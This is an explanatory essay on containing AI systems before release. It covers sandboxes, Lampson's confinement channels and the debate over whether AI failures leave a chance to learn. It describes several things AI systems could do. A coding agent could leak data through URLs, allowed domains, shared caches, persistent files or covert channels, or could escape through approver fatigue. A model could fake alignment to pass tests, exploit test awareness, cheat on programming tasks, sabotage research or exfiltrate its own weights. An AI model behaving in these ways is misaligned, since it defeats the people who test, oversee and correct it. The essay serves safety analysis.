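# Containing powerful AI systems before release: the case for building safeguards in advance

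## What it means to contain an AI system before release

Containing an AI system means limiting what it can reach and affect, whatever it tries to do. Developers do this with ordinary computer security tools, such as isolated machines, filtered networks and accounts with few permissions. They need containment most before they release a model to people outside the company, because until then nobody has much experience of how it behaves. People made most technologies safe by studying failures and fixing their causes, but some researchers argue that the worst failures of advanced AI would leave no one able to do that. If they are right, developers have to build and test safeguards before a system can act on the world.

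### Learning from failure

Civil aviation shows how the usual method works. After an accident, the country where it happened appoints an investigator-in-charge under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. Other countries with a stake may take part, including the one where the aircraft was assembled. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a chart from IATA, the airlines' trade association, a preliminary report with the facts is due within 30 days and a public final report within 12 months. If the work takes longer, an interim statement is due on each anniversary. The investigators do not apportion blame. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, their only aim is to produce information that helps prevent similar accidents.

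All this depends on conditions that mostly hold in aviation. A crash is hard to miss. Wreckage and flight recorders usually survive, so investigators can trace the fault. The manufacturer can then change the other aircraft of the same type, because the airlines still control them. And however terrible a crash is for the people on board, it does not bring down the rest of the fleet or stop the investigators from working. Where any of these conditions is missing, trial and error may not make people any safer.

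In software, containment failures are often hard to notice. The computer scientist Butler Lampson pointed out in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) that a program that leaks confidential data generally leaves no sign of it, unlike one that gives wrong answers, which at least leaves its user with evidence. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe the same difficulty in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). Once hostile content has steered an AI system into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

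The alternative to repairing faults after release is designing safeguards in advance. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, distinguishes "baked-in security", which engineers include from the design phase or soon after, from "add-on security", which they fit to a system already in operation. Aviation relies on both, and regulators certify a type of aircraft before it carries passengers. The drawback of designing in advance is that engineers must guess which faults will matter, while an accident investigator works from one that has already happened. A wrong guess costs money and protects nobody. So the case for building AI safeguards in advance is strong only if one of the conditions for trial and error fails, and much of the dispute is about whether one does.

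### Containment and alignment

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers intend. An aligned system would not try to delete a customer's files, and containment would keep the files out of reach if a system did try. Anthropic distinguishes training, written instructions and automated filters, which shape what a model tends to do, from the environment it runs in, which limits what it can do. Defences that shape tendencies sometimes fail. For example, the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, catches only about 83% of overeager actions before they execute.

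Barriers have flaws too. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, looked up the major products for isolating software and found that every one had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. At Anthropic, the standard products have held up in use, while components that its own engineers had built around them failed. These findings are compatible, because a product can have undiscovered flaws for years and still withstand everyone who has attacked it so far, but a much more capable attacker might find those flaws.

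Babcock and colleagues regard containment as a tool for testing whether alignment has worked, not as a lasting solution. They think a system's safety must eventually come from elsewhere, for example from learning what people value, or from "corrigibility", a disposition to help its makers find and correct its faults, or at least not to resist them. The tests need barriers because an unsafe system might have reason to falsify the results, or to copy itself to another computer before anyone had finished examining it.

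### Where a model first affects the outside world

Developers first train a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Internal use follows, often overlapping with training, as staff test the model and use it for work inside the company. Release, if it happens, comes last. Many companies' safety policies concentrate testing just before release, which the evaluation group METR argued is too late in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). Crash tests and clinical trials suit cars and medical devices because those products mainly endanger the buyer, but a powerful model can endanger the public before its developer releases it, and some of the harm could occur during training. Someone may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals that nobody gave it, by sabotaging research or moving its own weights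 off the company's machines.

METR adds that a company can end the risks that come from using a model by withdrawing it from the public or stopping its own staff from using it. Stopping a training run, however, does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights already exist. METR therefore wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and to secure the weights even earlier, much as laboratories that study dangerous pathogens take precautions long before anything leaves the building.

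An AI system may need to be contained before any of the dates a company announces. A model that only writes text for a researcher affects the world through that researcher. Once software runs the model's output as commands on a machine linked to other machines, the model can change things directly, and this can happen in a training run or an internal test. Such a system is usually called an agent, meaning an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal. Companies now give agents a great deal of access. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, an idea it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier.

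Agents also require a different kind of test. In an open-loop test, examiners score the model's outputs, but the outputs do not affect what comes next. For example, the model might propose a command for deleting old files, and a grader would mark the proposal without anyone running it. In a closed-loop test, the command runs in a simulated environment, the environment responds, and the model chooses its next step based on the result. Nothing is meant to leave the simulation. Only a closed-loop test can show how an agent behaves twenty steps into a task, after an early mistake has changed the situation. But it requires a computer that actually executes what the model writes, so the barrier around the simulation can fail, a risk that open-loop tests don't carry.

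That computer is normally a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which a program has restricted access to everything outside. The US standards institute NIST specifies in its glossary entry *Sandbox* that the program can reach only the system resources "for which the software is authorized". An air gap is stricter because the computer has no network connection to the outside world. Shirey notes that people still carry data across by hand, and they have to, since a test is useless if its results never come out. Babcock and colleagues add that disconnecting the network does not stop a system from tampering with the test itself, the monitoring software or the hardware on which it runs.

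### Lampson's confinement problem

The general problem is older than modern AI. Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program and must give it confidential data to work on. The customer wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. A solution must guarantee that any program, once confined, cannot leak the data, even if some programs can then no longer do their jobs.

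He sorted the possible leaks into three sorts of channel:

- **Storage channels** are places that the program can write to and someone else can read, at once or later. A file in the owner's directory is the obvious case. Lampson also showed that the mere fact of a file being open or closed can serve as a signal, one bit at a time.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. His example is the bill for the service, which the owner must see and which could have data encoded in its figures. A strict format cuts the capacity to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero.
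- **Covert channels** are effects that nobody intended as communication, such as the load that a program puts on the machine. Another program can observe the slowdown and read a message from it. However faint the effect, a suitable code will get the message through, though perhaps very slowly.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all of these leaks. Lampson judged this total isolation "quite impractical", because it would rule out even routine requests to the operating system, which can leak information. He proposed instead that a confined program may call programs the customer trusts, and that any other program it calls, directly or indirectly, must also be confined. The customer must be able to determine what the program sends through legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system must enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating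 spurious disk activity. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Lampson thought a trustworthy system was possible, but doubted there was any rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seemed likely to reduce performance unreasonably, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Closing the storage and legitimate channels first still makes sense for AI. Lampson's program had an accomplice, its owner, who knew where to look for the signal, while a model under test may have no accomplice watching its processor load. But the model can do plenty of harm through an ordinary connection that lets it change something at the other end, which Lampson did not have to consider because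 he was concerned with secrets.

### A coding agent and its ways out

Suppose a company gives an agent a copy of a program and asks it to fix a bug. The agent works in a sandbox, where it may run code, install packages (components that other programmers publish) and read web pages, but it doesn't have permission to send anything to anyone.

An AI system sends data out even when it only reads the web, because fetching a page transmits the page's address, and websites commonly record the addresses that visitors request. An address can contain private data, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, and a list of trusted sites is only a partial remedy because a trusted site may redirect the visitor elsewhere. OpenAI therefore lets an agent automatically open only addresses that an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already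 found on the public web. A page may also contain hidden instructions that the agent then follows. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, searches a stored index instead of live pages by default, though OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

Installing packages means contacting the sites that host them. The preset list of allowed domains in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* has about seventy entries, including GitHub, where people can publish code as well as download it. Anthropic learned how much this matters when data left one of its products through a domain the product needed to function, even though the sandbox had worked as designed. Anthropic now thinks of each permitted domain as "a capability grant" that allows everything a visitor can do there. Codex users can block ordinary uploads by limiting the agent to requests that retrieve information,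 but those requests still send an address, which can contain data. The package itself is a stranger's code and may be harmful when it runs.

Running code lets the agent write files, and some files outlast the task. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that if the agent can write where the computer keeps its programs or start-up settings, other users or programs may later run what it left there, with wider permissions than the agent had. Limits on files and limits on the network depend on each other, because an agent with free access to files could alter the system to get a connection, and one with a free connection could send out any files it can read. Business customers who use the same Codex environment share its caches, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, and an agent that could alter such a cache would have one of Lampson's storage channels. An agent that could reach passwords or access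 keys could also use every service they unlock. The code's use of the processor is a covert channel for anyone who can measure it.

Codex closes many of these paths at once. A setup phase runs online and installs what the project needs. The system then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline unless the user decides otherwise. This comes fairly close to total isolation, and it has the drawback that Lampson foresaw. If the agent needs another package halfway through, it cannot download it, and somebody has to decide whether to open the network.

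An AI system can also escape containment through the person who approves its requests. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic also reports that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. Running the agent in a sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%.

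The repaired program also has to leave the sandbox, because producing it is the agent's purpose. Once a programmer accepts the changes, they run outside the sandbox with whatever permissions the company's own software has. Lampson could limit the information in the bill to a few bits by fixing its format, but nobody can do that to several hundred lines of code and still have the fault repaired. Someone therefore has to read the code before accepting it, as OpenAI tells its users always to do.

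## The argument that some AI failures leave no chance to learn

The main argument for building AI safeguards in advance, that some failures would leave nobody able to learn from them, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable enough AI system could cause an irreversible failure, after which the people harmed can no longer correct the system or undo the damage.
2. A system's behaviour below that level of capability is weak evidence of how it would behave above it.
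3. Some faults stay hidden until a system reaches that level.
4. Safeguards must therefore work the first time anyone needs them.

If someone is going to build an AI system that could fail irreversibly, that alone means its safeguards have to work the first time. The claims about weak evidence and hidden faults support a further point, that practice on weaker systems will not prepare engineers to achieve this. Few people in the debate deny that an irreversible failure would leave no second attempt. They disagree about whether AI could cause one and how much practice helps.

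### Mistakes that nobody can repair

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Machines already acted much faster than people, he argued, so a person might not understand what a machine had done until long after it had finished. Programs that learned to play checkers could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener doubted that an off switch would be enough, because the operator might not find out in time that the machine needed switching off. He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient falls over because they can't sense where their limbs are. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine whose action is "fast and irrevocable" had better be quite sure they have given it the right purpose.

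Wiener's most serious example was war. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day control the button in a push-button war. Nobody could train them on real wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first, and weapons change too quickly for the experience to stay relevant. The programmers would have to use war games instead. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. Wiener's example already contains most of the modern argument, including the worry that good results in a simulation may not carry over to the real thing.

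Wiener also gave a milder example, in which an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He can't undo that, but other factory owners can learn from his failure because it doesn't ruin them too.

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. People can recover from an "endurable" disaster, or at least find ways of coping, while a "terminal" one kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. A risk that is both global and terminal is existential, and Bostrom thought trial and error unworkable for such risks. Human institutions developed through repeated accidents, wars and epidemics, which always left people able to draw lessons. Nobody has such experience with existential disasters, so people may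 find it hard to take them as seriously as they should. Bostrom called for foresight and a willingness to accept the sacrifices that prevention requires before the danger has appeared.

Bostrom counted the first atomic bomb test as the first existential risk that people created, because some of those involved had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have, but the people deciding had to go by what they knew then. They could not safely test whether it would, so they had to rely on calculation, and the physics was good enough for that. The AI case is harder because there is no comparable theory of how an advanced AI system will behave. In Bostrom's AI scenario, the makers of a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, mistakenly gave it goals that led it to annihilate humanity. He simply assumed that its intelligence would give it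 the power to do so.

In a 2017 essay for public radio, *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark wrote that people messed up with fire and invented fire extinguishers, then messed up with cars and invented seat belts. With nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI, he wrote, even one mistake is unacceptable. He described the study of AI risk as safety engineering and compared it to the work of the Apollo programme's leaders, who thought through everything that could go wrong before they sent astronauts to the Moon. The nuclear comparison is inexact. Bostrom pointed out that a limited nuclear war, between India and Pakistan for instance, would be terrible for the cities involved but would not be an existential risk. The argument against trial and error depends on mistakes that leave no one able to learn from them, and a mistake can be unacceptable without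 being that severe.

### The "first critical try"

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) applies the argument to how developers build AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. In the revised version published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, Yudkowsky writes that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system so capable that it would kill everyone if it were unaligned. He does not think the problem is impossible, and he expects that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas were sound. But there are no retries after extinction, and he thinks time is short because he expects several other developers to reach the same capability about two years after the leader.

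Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn many things from weaker systems beforehand, but he doubts that this will be enough. His reasons support both the claim about weak evidence and the claim about hidden faults.

He begins with training, in which developers let a model act, score the result and adjust the model. They can't do this with actions that would kill them, so they have to train the model where its mistakes are harmless, and the effects of that training then have to carry over to situations where mistakes are dangerous. He adds that a more intelligent system has options a weaker one never had, so the weaker system's good behaviour may not show how the stronger one would use them.

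Some faults may also have no reason to appear early. A system gains from pretending to be aligned only if it understands that its makers would otherwise correct it and it can fool them. Yudkowsky guesses, while admitting he has little to go on, that this kind of deception appears about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, in which case about half of the problems would first arise in systems that were already hiding things from their makers. An AI system also cannot really face the choice of whether to overpower its makers until it is able to, and by then it may be too late to correct it.

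He also expects capabilities to rise quickly, so several safeguards might fail at once. He cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection shaped people to have descendants, and for a long time their behavior roughly served that end. Then, in a short burst of technical progress, they invented contraception and much else. This is a single case, and evolution is not a deliberate attempt to teach.

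Developers might avoid the problem of faults that appear late by deliberately producing them early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help if developers could forecast all the dangerous faults, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still worked in the stronger system, but he thinks that sounds hard.

He is an odd source to cite in a case for containment, because he expects little from it. He writes that sealing an AI system off "can only work on relatively weak AGIs", since the people who read its output are not secure. Anyone who uses his argument to support containment therefore has to believe that some systems are strong enough to be worth testing behind a barrier but too weak to get past it.

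Some direct evidence shows that good behaviour in a test can mislead. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) collects examples from simple systems. In one, a programmer evolved software to classify images, and it did extremely well because it was timing how long each image took to load, which revealed the database the image came from. In another, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that the people rating it thought it had succeeded. In a third, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. Reproduction rates started rising again anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop reproducing when they met them. This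 is a very simple form of test awareness, a system's recognition, right or wrong, that someone is testing it.

The people running these experiments noticed what had happened, and nobody was hurt. The examples suggest that tests can give false reassurance even when a system has little or no intelligence, but also that people can discover this while the stakes are low.

*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties the critical try to the first point at which AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. The paper allows that there may be no such point. This definition helps because it makes irreversibility depend on a system's power rather than its intelligence. A system that already ran a country's infrastructure might have such an advantage even if a more intelligent one that depended on people for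 its electricity, hardware and money did not.

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, simplified the argument for a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their online supplement, quoted in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides time into Before, when an AI is too weak to kill its developers or resist being aligned, and After, when one or more superintelligences could kill everyone if they preferred to. Developers have to align the AI in the first period, and the alignment must survive into the second. The same discussion suggests that an AI system that expected stronger rivals might gamble on a takeover with only a 10% chance of success, and that people would learn a great deal from this warning if the attempt failed. But a system with a 95% chance would still be in a situation that no earlier system had faced, so the warning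 would help only if people used it to prepare for something they had not yet seen.

Spaceflight offers a smaller-scale comparison. Controllers lost contact with NASA's $813 million Mars Observer probe after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. According to *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, the best guess is that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the feed lines during the months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. The probe first met the conditions that exposed the fault when it was already beyond repair. The loss ended only that mission, since NASA could still build other probes. The case shows that a fault can stay hidden until it is too late to fix, but it does not show that AI would produce what Bostrom called a terminal failure.

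### How trial and error can fail without a sudden disaster

Yudkowsky's version of the argument depends on a fairly sharp threshold. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, showed that trial and error can break down without one. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and change it, but this stops working if they can't see what goes wrong.

This can happen when people reward the absence of visible problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers whenever fewer error messages appear on a dashboard, so the developers soon make the software fail silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI, carries the same danger. People rate a model's outputs, and training favours whatever they rate highly. This fixes some faults, but it also favours faults where people habitually overlook them, even if the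 model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works perfectly, but never thinks to ask whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb. Consulting a second AI doesn't necessarily help, because people may not be able to tell which AI is right if the two disagree. A medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder would have the same problem if two advisers disagreed about whether a neighbour's strange powder would explode.

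His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Its harm to people became clear only after decades of use on a huge scale. The example is awkward for advocates of containment, because no test in a sealed laboratory before release would have revealed that harm. Where damage builds up slowly across a whole society, the only thing that helps is knowing in advance what to measure and continuing to measure it after release.

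Wentworth recommends that researchers concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails, because he thinks people will probably survive the others anyway. This is sensible advice, but it gives no reason to think that those cases are likely. He does answer the objection that humanity has survived even though organisations hide problems from themselves all the time. He says it was hard to wipe out the human species with twentieth-century capabilities.

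### Ten releases with a 5% risk each

Suppose that a company makes ten releases, each with an independent 5% chance of failure. The chance that all ten go well is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 40%. For *n* independent releases, each with a chance *p* of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure.

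If the harm from each failure is limited, a 40% chance of at least one may be acceptable. On average, the ten releases bring 9.5 successes and 0.5 failures. If a success gains one unit and a failure loses five, the average gain is 9.5 minus 2.5, or seven units, and the company should continue. Over a hundred releases it can expect 95 successes and five failures, or fewer failures if it learns from the early ones.

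If each release has a 5% chance of failure and the first failure ends the series, the average number of successes before it is 0.95 divided by 0.05, or 19. A company that plans a hundred releases will average about 19 successes, and so will one that plans a thousand. The chance of getting through all hundred is about 0.6%. Nobody can use the lessons of the failure, since there is no next release. If the failure is one of Bostrom's existential disasters, the loss also includes everything else that people would have done.

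Reducing the risk before the first failure is then the only thing that helps. For the chance of a failure over ten releases to fall to 1%, the risk per release would have to be about 0.1%, fifty times lower than in the example. Learning from tests and near misses also makes a large difference. If it halved an initial 5% risk with every release, the chance of ever having a failure would stay just under 10%, however many releases followed. About half of that would come from the first release, before developers had learned anything.

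The 40% figure for ten releases is probably too high, because it assumes that the risks are independent. One company's releases share staff, methods and perhaps faults. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that the company's whole approach is unsafe and no risk otherwise, so the risk over ten releases is still only 5%. On the other hand, the risk per release may grow as systems become more capable, and releases by several companies at once add to the total risk. Ten safe releases wouldn't prove that the risk is low, because even with an independent 5% risk each, all ten would go well 60% of the time.

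Containment can limit the harm from a failure that would otherwise leave no chance to learn. If a system does something disastrous in a simulation, its developers can see it and try again. But this works only while the barrier holds. If the system could cause an irreversible failure, even testing it risks that failure, and each further test is another chance for the barrier to fail.

### The safety lost by forbidding trials

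The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected to this style of reasoning in *Searching for Safety* (1988), long before it became common in debates about AI. He argued that people are less safe under "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try anything new until they can guarantee that it will do no harm. Many of the things that protect us also carry risks, and we learn to use them safely only by using them. Money spent on imagined dangers also can't be spent on real ones. He preferred resilience, the capacity to cope with surprises and recover from them, which societies acquire by making many small trials and correcting errors early. He thought anticipating dangers made sense where people could predict them well and knew what to do about them.

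Tegmark's essay argues for caution, but it also suggests how much harm caution might do. He hopes AI will prevent traffic deaths and help cure cancers. If he is right, each year of delay harms people AI could have helped, and they are much easier to overlook than the victims of an accident.

Wildavsky's method relies on trials staying small, and Bostrom denies that they do when the risk is existential. A society cannot be resilient to something that destroys its ability to recover. Wildavsky's objection applies fully to a ban on building advanced AI, because a ban would forbid the trials. Containment allows the trials and tries to keep them small, which is close to what he recommended. He could still object that the safeguards are expensive and rest on guesses about the danger, so they may guard against the wrong thing.

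Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, updated the case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method is quick, but people and organisations are slow to adopt it, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and this leaves time to notice problems and respond. They think policies designed around a sudden superintelligence could backfire, because limiting AI to a few organisations makes society more fragile if one of them makes a mistake. They want governments to strengthen defences that would be useful whatever happens, such as computer security. They doubt the premise that a failure of AI would be irreversible.

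Slow public adoption does little to limit what happens inside an AI company, though, and developers have been quick to trust their own systems, as Anthropic was when it widened Claude's access to its internal services. If an irreversible failure began with internal use, the caution of hospitals and banks would not prevent it. That caution might still limit the damage, because an escaped system could do less if people had not yet given it much control.

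### Learning from smaller failures

Paul Christiano, a longtime alignment researcher, agrees with more of Yudkowsky's argument than most critics do. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that powerful AI systems could deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, and that this might happen abruptly. He also accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the further claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from failures before it, and he accuses Yudkowsky of often conflating the two. The charge is a little unfair to *AGI Ruin*, which allows for learning from weaker systems, though Yudkowsky plainly expects much less from such learning than Christiano does.

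Christiano gives several reasons to expect more chances to learn. Researchers can already build toy versions of alignment failures and experiment on them. They also have standards for understanding a model's internals, which they cannot yet meet but can use to measure progress. He thinks developers need not make a great leap from safe systems to dangerous ones, because they can keep training as intelligence gradually increases. He also expects somewhat weaker systems to come before any system able to overpower everyone, and these would either do serious harm in more mundane ways or speed up research, including research on alignment. A system that concealed its abilities would do badly in training, which constantly selects for impressive performance.

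He also disputes the comparison with evolution. AI training seems to him more like animal breeding, because breeders choose the traits they want. If people had bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, he thinks humans would probably have those traits today, though the breeding might fail at a level of ability far beyond the present one.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most directly about deception. Yudkowsky worries that once systems begin to deceive, researchers won't be able to see any of the later problems. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception itself in advance. If they fail to solve it, they are doomed anyway, but if they succeed, they can go on to study the rest. This is a good answer to the claim that half the problems can't be studied in advance, but it relies heavily on solving deception. Researchers would need to know that they had really solved it,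 and had not just taught a system to deceive them better.

Gradual progress does not remove the threshold either. Even if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, one of them will be the first that could take over. Gradual progress does provide more evidence from just below that point, and smaller steps should make the evidence better. The failures that occur also have to be visible and small enough to study. OpenAI's agents reached external computers during testing in July 2026, which fits Christiano's expectation that lesser failures come first.

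He is much less optimistic about institutions than about science. Companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure will not force them to solve it until it is too late. Researchers will have to rely on careful reasoning more than in most fields. He thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affects the scientific one much less. This supports requiring tests in advance, because developers could learn what they need to know but may have no commercial reason to do so.

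Some people who think careful iteration might work are still wary of relying on it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, considers whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and gradually improve it until it accepts correction in all situations. Its author still thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and probably fail.

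### Repeated testing and its effect on the tests

Bowman (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, defends trial and error in *Putting up Bumpers*, named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would train a model and examine it in several largely independent ways, for example by studying its internal workings and by trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Once the model seemed well aligned, they would start using it inside and outside the company and keep monitoring it. Bowman thinks that half a dozen good methods together could catch any dangerous misalignment in a system of roughly human expert ability, although none is reliable enough alone.

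As a small example, he cites tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, which showed the model cheating on programming tasks. Anthropic partly fixed this by adjusting the training. Bowman reported in 2025 that there had been essentially no natural case of a misaligned model that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This record is encouraging, but it comes from systems less capable than those that worry Yudkowsky. Someone who considers such systems weak evidence would expect the same record.

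Bowman concedes that the method makes its own tests less reliable with repeated use. Whenever developers find a problem, change the training and run the same tests again, they apply some selection pressure in favour of models that pass, whether or not those models are aligned. Ofria's organisms evolved to get around his test in the same way. Bowman thinks developers with excellent and varied tests might repeat this cycle thousands of times without much harm, but with two or three tests and bad luck, a handful of rounds could let a dangerous model through.

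He adds that the size of the problem depends on how likely misalignment was to begin with. Suppose that the tests catch 90% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one, and that developers retrain from scratch until a model passes. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 9% of the models that pass are misaligned. If nine in ten do, the figure rises to about 47% with the same tests. Developers need about two attempts on average to get a pass in the first case and about five in the second. A long run of failed attempts is therefore a reason to suspect the model that finally passes, even before selection pressure has weakened the tests.

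Bowman says the method also has limits. With systems well beyond human ability, present training methods may stop producing aligned models, and a system might evade the tests in ways no human tester would have considered. He hopes that AI systems that can do research at about human level will have found better methods by then. So he does not really contradict Yudkowsky about the first critical try, since he is proposing a way to get useful and trustworthy systems before it arrives. He admits that his approach gives up on highly confident arguments for safety.

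### Which premises carry the conclusion

The argument depends mostly on the premise that some failures are irreversible. If developers could repair any damage, weak evidence and hidden faults would lead only to unpleasant surprises, like those engineers face in other fields. This premise also has the least direct evidence, because nobody can observe an irreversible failure and then report on it. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare called their central thesis unproven and listed three questions they had not settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

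Evidence that AI systems still depended on human cooperation at many points would weaken this premise, as would evidence that people could cut off a misbehaving system even after it had spread, or that independent systems reliably exposed one another. A series of serious failures that people managed to reverse would also weaken it, though less if each had involved a system far too weak to take over. The premise would be stronger if AI systems rapidly became more capable and had wide access to money and infrastructure.

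If an AI failure could be irreversible, the main remaining question is how far developers can trust tests on weaker systems. They could examine this by using smaller models to predict how safely a larger one would behave, and publishing the prediction before training it. A long record of accurate predictions would make a sudden change in behavior less likely, while repeated surprises would support Yudkowsky's claim that weaker systems are poor evidence. The record can never extend past the most capable system anyone has run, so predicting the safety of a more capable one would always require extrapolation, though possibly over a small gap in capability.

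The claim about hidden faults can be tested with a different kind of experiment. One team trains a model to be misaligned and to conceal it, and another team tries to find the fault without knowing what it is. Bowman proposes exercises like this. If the second team regularly missed the faults, developers would know that a clean result is weak evidence of safety. Regularly finding them would weaken the claim only somewhat, because a model can be misaligned in a great many ways and the first team can plant only the faults it has thought of.

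## OpenAI's policy of learning from gradual release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made the fullest case for learning from use. Under its policy of "iterative deployment", it releases a series of increasingly capable models, watches how people use each one and uses what it learns to make the next one safer. It also tests models before release, but doubts that anyone can predict every problem from theory or laboratory work.

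### The four stages of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. The company called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released the versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

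*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that during those nine months, OpenAI staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no sign that anyone had started writing the code for it. Most of those people seemed to know little about machine learning.

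Outside researchers also studied the larger versions before the public got them. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI became more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and demonstrated this for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but thought this too unreliable to use alone.

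MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI concluded both the staged release of GPT-2 and the research partnerships were worth repeating. But much of the most useful evidence came from the partners, who had access to versions the public couldn't use. The GPT-2 release is therefore at least as good an argument for giving a model to selected outsiders first as it is for learning from public release.

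Solaiman and colleagues admitted that highly skilled groups, such as those backed by governments, were much harder to monitor than amateurs on forums. Withholding GPT-2 also became less useful because students had reproduced it and other developers had released larger models by November.

OpenAI could not reverse any of the four releases, because it had published the weights and could not take back downloaded copies. Staged release also works only if the developer can keep the later stages secret. Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

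### OpenAI's reasons for releasing early and often

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI gave three main reasons for its policy. First, developers learn things from real use that they would not have guessed, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. Second, a gradual transition gives people and governments time to see the benefits and harms for themselves, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes are fairly low. Third, releasing weaker versions first reduces how often developers have only "one shot to get it right".

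In giving that last reason, OpenAI accepts much of what Yudkowsky says about the first critical try. It agrees that having only one attempt would be dangerous, and hopes to avoid this by making each step small. The company also said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of release began to outweigh the benefits, for instance if release helped malicious users or sped up an unsafe race.

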